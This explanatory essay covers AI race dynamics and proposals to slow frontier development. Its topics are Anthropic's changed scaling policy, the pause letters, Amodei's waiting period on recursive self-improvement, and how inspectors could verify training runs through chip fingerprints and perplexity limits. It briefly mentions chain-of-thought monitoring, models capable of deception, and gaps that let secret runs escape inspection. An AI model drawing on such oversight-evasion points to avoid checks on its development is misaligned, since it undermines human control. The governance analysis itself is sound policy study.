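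Trust is harder to achieve when there are more developers. If a company has five rivals and each is 80 per cent likely to hold back, independently of the rest, the chance that all five will hold back is only 33 per cent.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early set of if-then commitments. The company promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies similarly promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

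These promises weakened as competition increased. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In January 2026 Amodei published another essay on AI's dangers. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complained that Amodei had ruled out doing much on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. The following month Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

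Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

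In the table's terms, Anthropic was denying that an extra racer adds to the danger. If the chance of disaster is 5 per cent however many developers race, a developer that expects a rival to race should race too, because holding back costs it money and protects nobody. If a careful developer's presence lowers the risk, the case for joining is stronger. Critics reply that a strong competitor makes everyone else hurry, and Amodei concedes part of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that being ahead helps Anthropic raise the industry's safety standards but "also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that its participation helps.

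Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern with Time: without the old policy's tripwire, the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that triggered an alarm. The new condition is also hardest to meet when developers are close together, which is when a pause is most needed. If three developers are level and each will pause only when it has a clear lead, none will pause. A promise to pause if the others do would be more useful, because a developer that makes it doesn't fall behind if the others refuse, and if all three make it, they all pause.

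Anthropic's conduct in late 2026 was more cautious than its policy required. According to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

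This is evidence that a company can hold back while its competitors carry on. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But six weeks is a short time, and a company can end such measures as soon as they become expensive. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes them as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

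### Calls for everyone to slow down

A joint slowdown would avoid the penalty for stopping alone. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by Max Tegmark, made the first prominent call for one in an open letter in March 2023, and organised a shorter statement on superintelligence in October 2025. The next call was an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, in July 2026, and Amodei adopted the phrase that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the main passage.

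| Call | What developers should do | What would end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A period of at least six months, in which to write shared safety protocols |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Not build superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
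| Amodei, September 2026 | Keep training, but more slowly, and let outside evaluators in | No fixed end, since the pace depends on whether safety work keeps up |
| Pachocki, November 2026 | Stay below a shared limit on capability | A concrete advance in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the chain of thought |

More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, but no leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed it and launched an AI company, xAI, within months. The letter may have helped put AI safety on governments' agendas, since Britain held the first international summit on the subject that November, but ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have done so anyway. The 2025 statement had supporters from both ends of American politics. Its closest legislative result so far is the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence, which has not passed.

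Amodei asked for less and got a quicker response from the industry. His plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have employee-like access and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too. Musk endorsed the essay in three words, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he did not expect research to slow, only that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

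Evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. However, thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies promised full access but have withheld some of it to protect their trade secrets. The companies have been slower to agree on the pace itself. In October, Altman took his staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. By the end of November, the two companies favoured limits tied to capability, but neither had named a figure at which everyone would stop.

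Representative Casar responded to Amodei's second essay by calling again for a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also cites safety experts who think Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

The most specific part of Amodei's plan concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. He wants to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic has already imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

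Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to build and each generation halves the time needed for the next. Without a wait, ten generations take just under 24 months, and the tenth takes less than a day. With a 90-day wait between generations, the same ten take about 51 months, and each new one arrives at least 90 days after the one before, however fast the models become. With a 14-day wait, they take about 28 months.

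The waiting period therefore matters most in the scenario that worries people most, and it delays ordinary development much less. It would also give testers far more time than the three days Apollo Research had with Astra. But a fixed wait does not depend on what testers find, so people have to be able to extend it when results are bad. A developer that waits alone also falls further behind with each generation, which is presumably why Amodei wants the rule made compulsory.

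### Could a slowdown backfire?

Amodei opposes a full pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he thinks America has room for some delay. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would therefore use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China, but Anthropic could lose its position among American companies. Several delays of that length would use up the whole lead if China did not slow down as well.

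The objection about China is strong against a long unilateral pause but weak against a short one. It also assumes that the winner can control what it builds. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be equally dangerous whichever country built it. The blogger thezvi thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei does and wants him to say whether he would support a pause that bound everyone. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition is about China and how much is about AI's benefits or his confidence that developers can build it safely.

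A pause could also make later progress more sudden, because computing power would accumulate in the meantime. If the largest training run normally grows fourfold each year, developers who kept buying chips during a two-year pause could make a sixteenfold jump when it ended, skipping the intermediate models that might have revealed a problem. If the pause discouraged them from buying chips, and the only gain was a 40 per cent yearly improvement in the chips, the jump would be about twofold. A government could prevent either jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps after the pause.

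Better methods are harder to restrict than chips, because researchers can develop them in small experiments. One METR employee, speaking personally in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A cap on computing power alone would let those gains accumulate. This is a good argument for limits on capability, which Amodei prefers, and for applying the waiting period to research as well as to products.

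A pause might also deprive safety researchers of the models they need. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, and he compares studying their risks to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for such research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The needs of safety research therefore now favour a pause. However, developers could say every year that the next model will teach them more, so they need to explain which questions today's models cannot answer and why the answers are worth the added danger.

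Some people suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker that rules made for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the regulations and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling AI's regulators.

Amodei's proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers the complaint about legal costs. A limit that stops the leaders also gives followers time to catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. It could still keep newcomers out if the leaders chose the tests that companies must pass to continue. Under competition law, an agreement between rivals to slow down can also look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Both problems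 are reasons for independent regulators and open standards, but a limit could make people safer whatever a company's motive for proposing it.

### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. Suppose one chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, can manage in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days then needs

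10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips to finish in three months. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellites can see data centres of that size, and governments could also track who buys the most advanced chips, because only a few companies make them. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only a tenth as many chips and could fit inside an ordinary data centre. Spreading the larger run over a year would take about 8,000 chips, and newer chips reduce all these chip and power requirements.

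Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In a 2023 paper, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the developer's declared training could have produced those fingerprints. If a secret run used 1 per cent of the chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors could not sample chips that a smuggler had kept off the register.

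Even good records of computing use would leave important things unknown. Reinforcement learning consists largely of a model attempting tasks, so from outside it can look like the model serving customers. Inspectors who counted operations would not know how efficient a developer's methods had become or whether the finished model was safe. Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions by asking staff what a run is for and reading internal documents, but only if the developer admitted them.

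A shared limit must also mean the same thing at each company. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes their perplexity per token look better. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 700 on a logarithmic scale, one that divides it into 1,000 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 1,250 scores a seemingly better 0.56. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would remove this discrepancy.

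It would not solve the problem that perplexity leaves out later training. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no comparable figures are available from other laboratories, so for now nobody could tell whether a competitor had crossed a perplexity limit.

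### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit AI development. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but also said they would go on competing.

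Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement but doesn't describe the guardrails, so the narrower statements from Bessent and Xinhua are better evidence of what the leaders discussed.

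At the regional summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that arguments over American limits on chip exports remain unresolved. Those limits help preserve the lead that would let the United States delay briefly without falling behind, but they also give China a reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to hold it back.

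The dialogue could still affect the race. If the two sides share test results and accident reports, their estimates of the risk may converge, and in the two-developer example a small change in those estimates was enough to make a pause possible. But neither government has promised to limit training, so inspectors would not yet have an agreement to verify.
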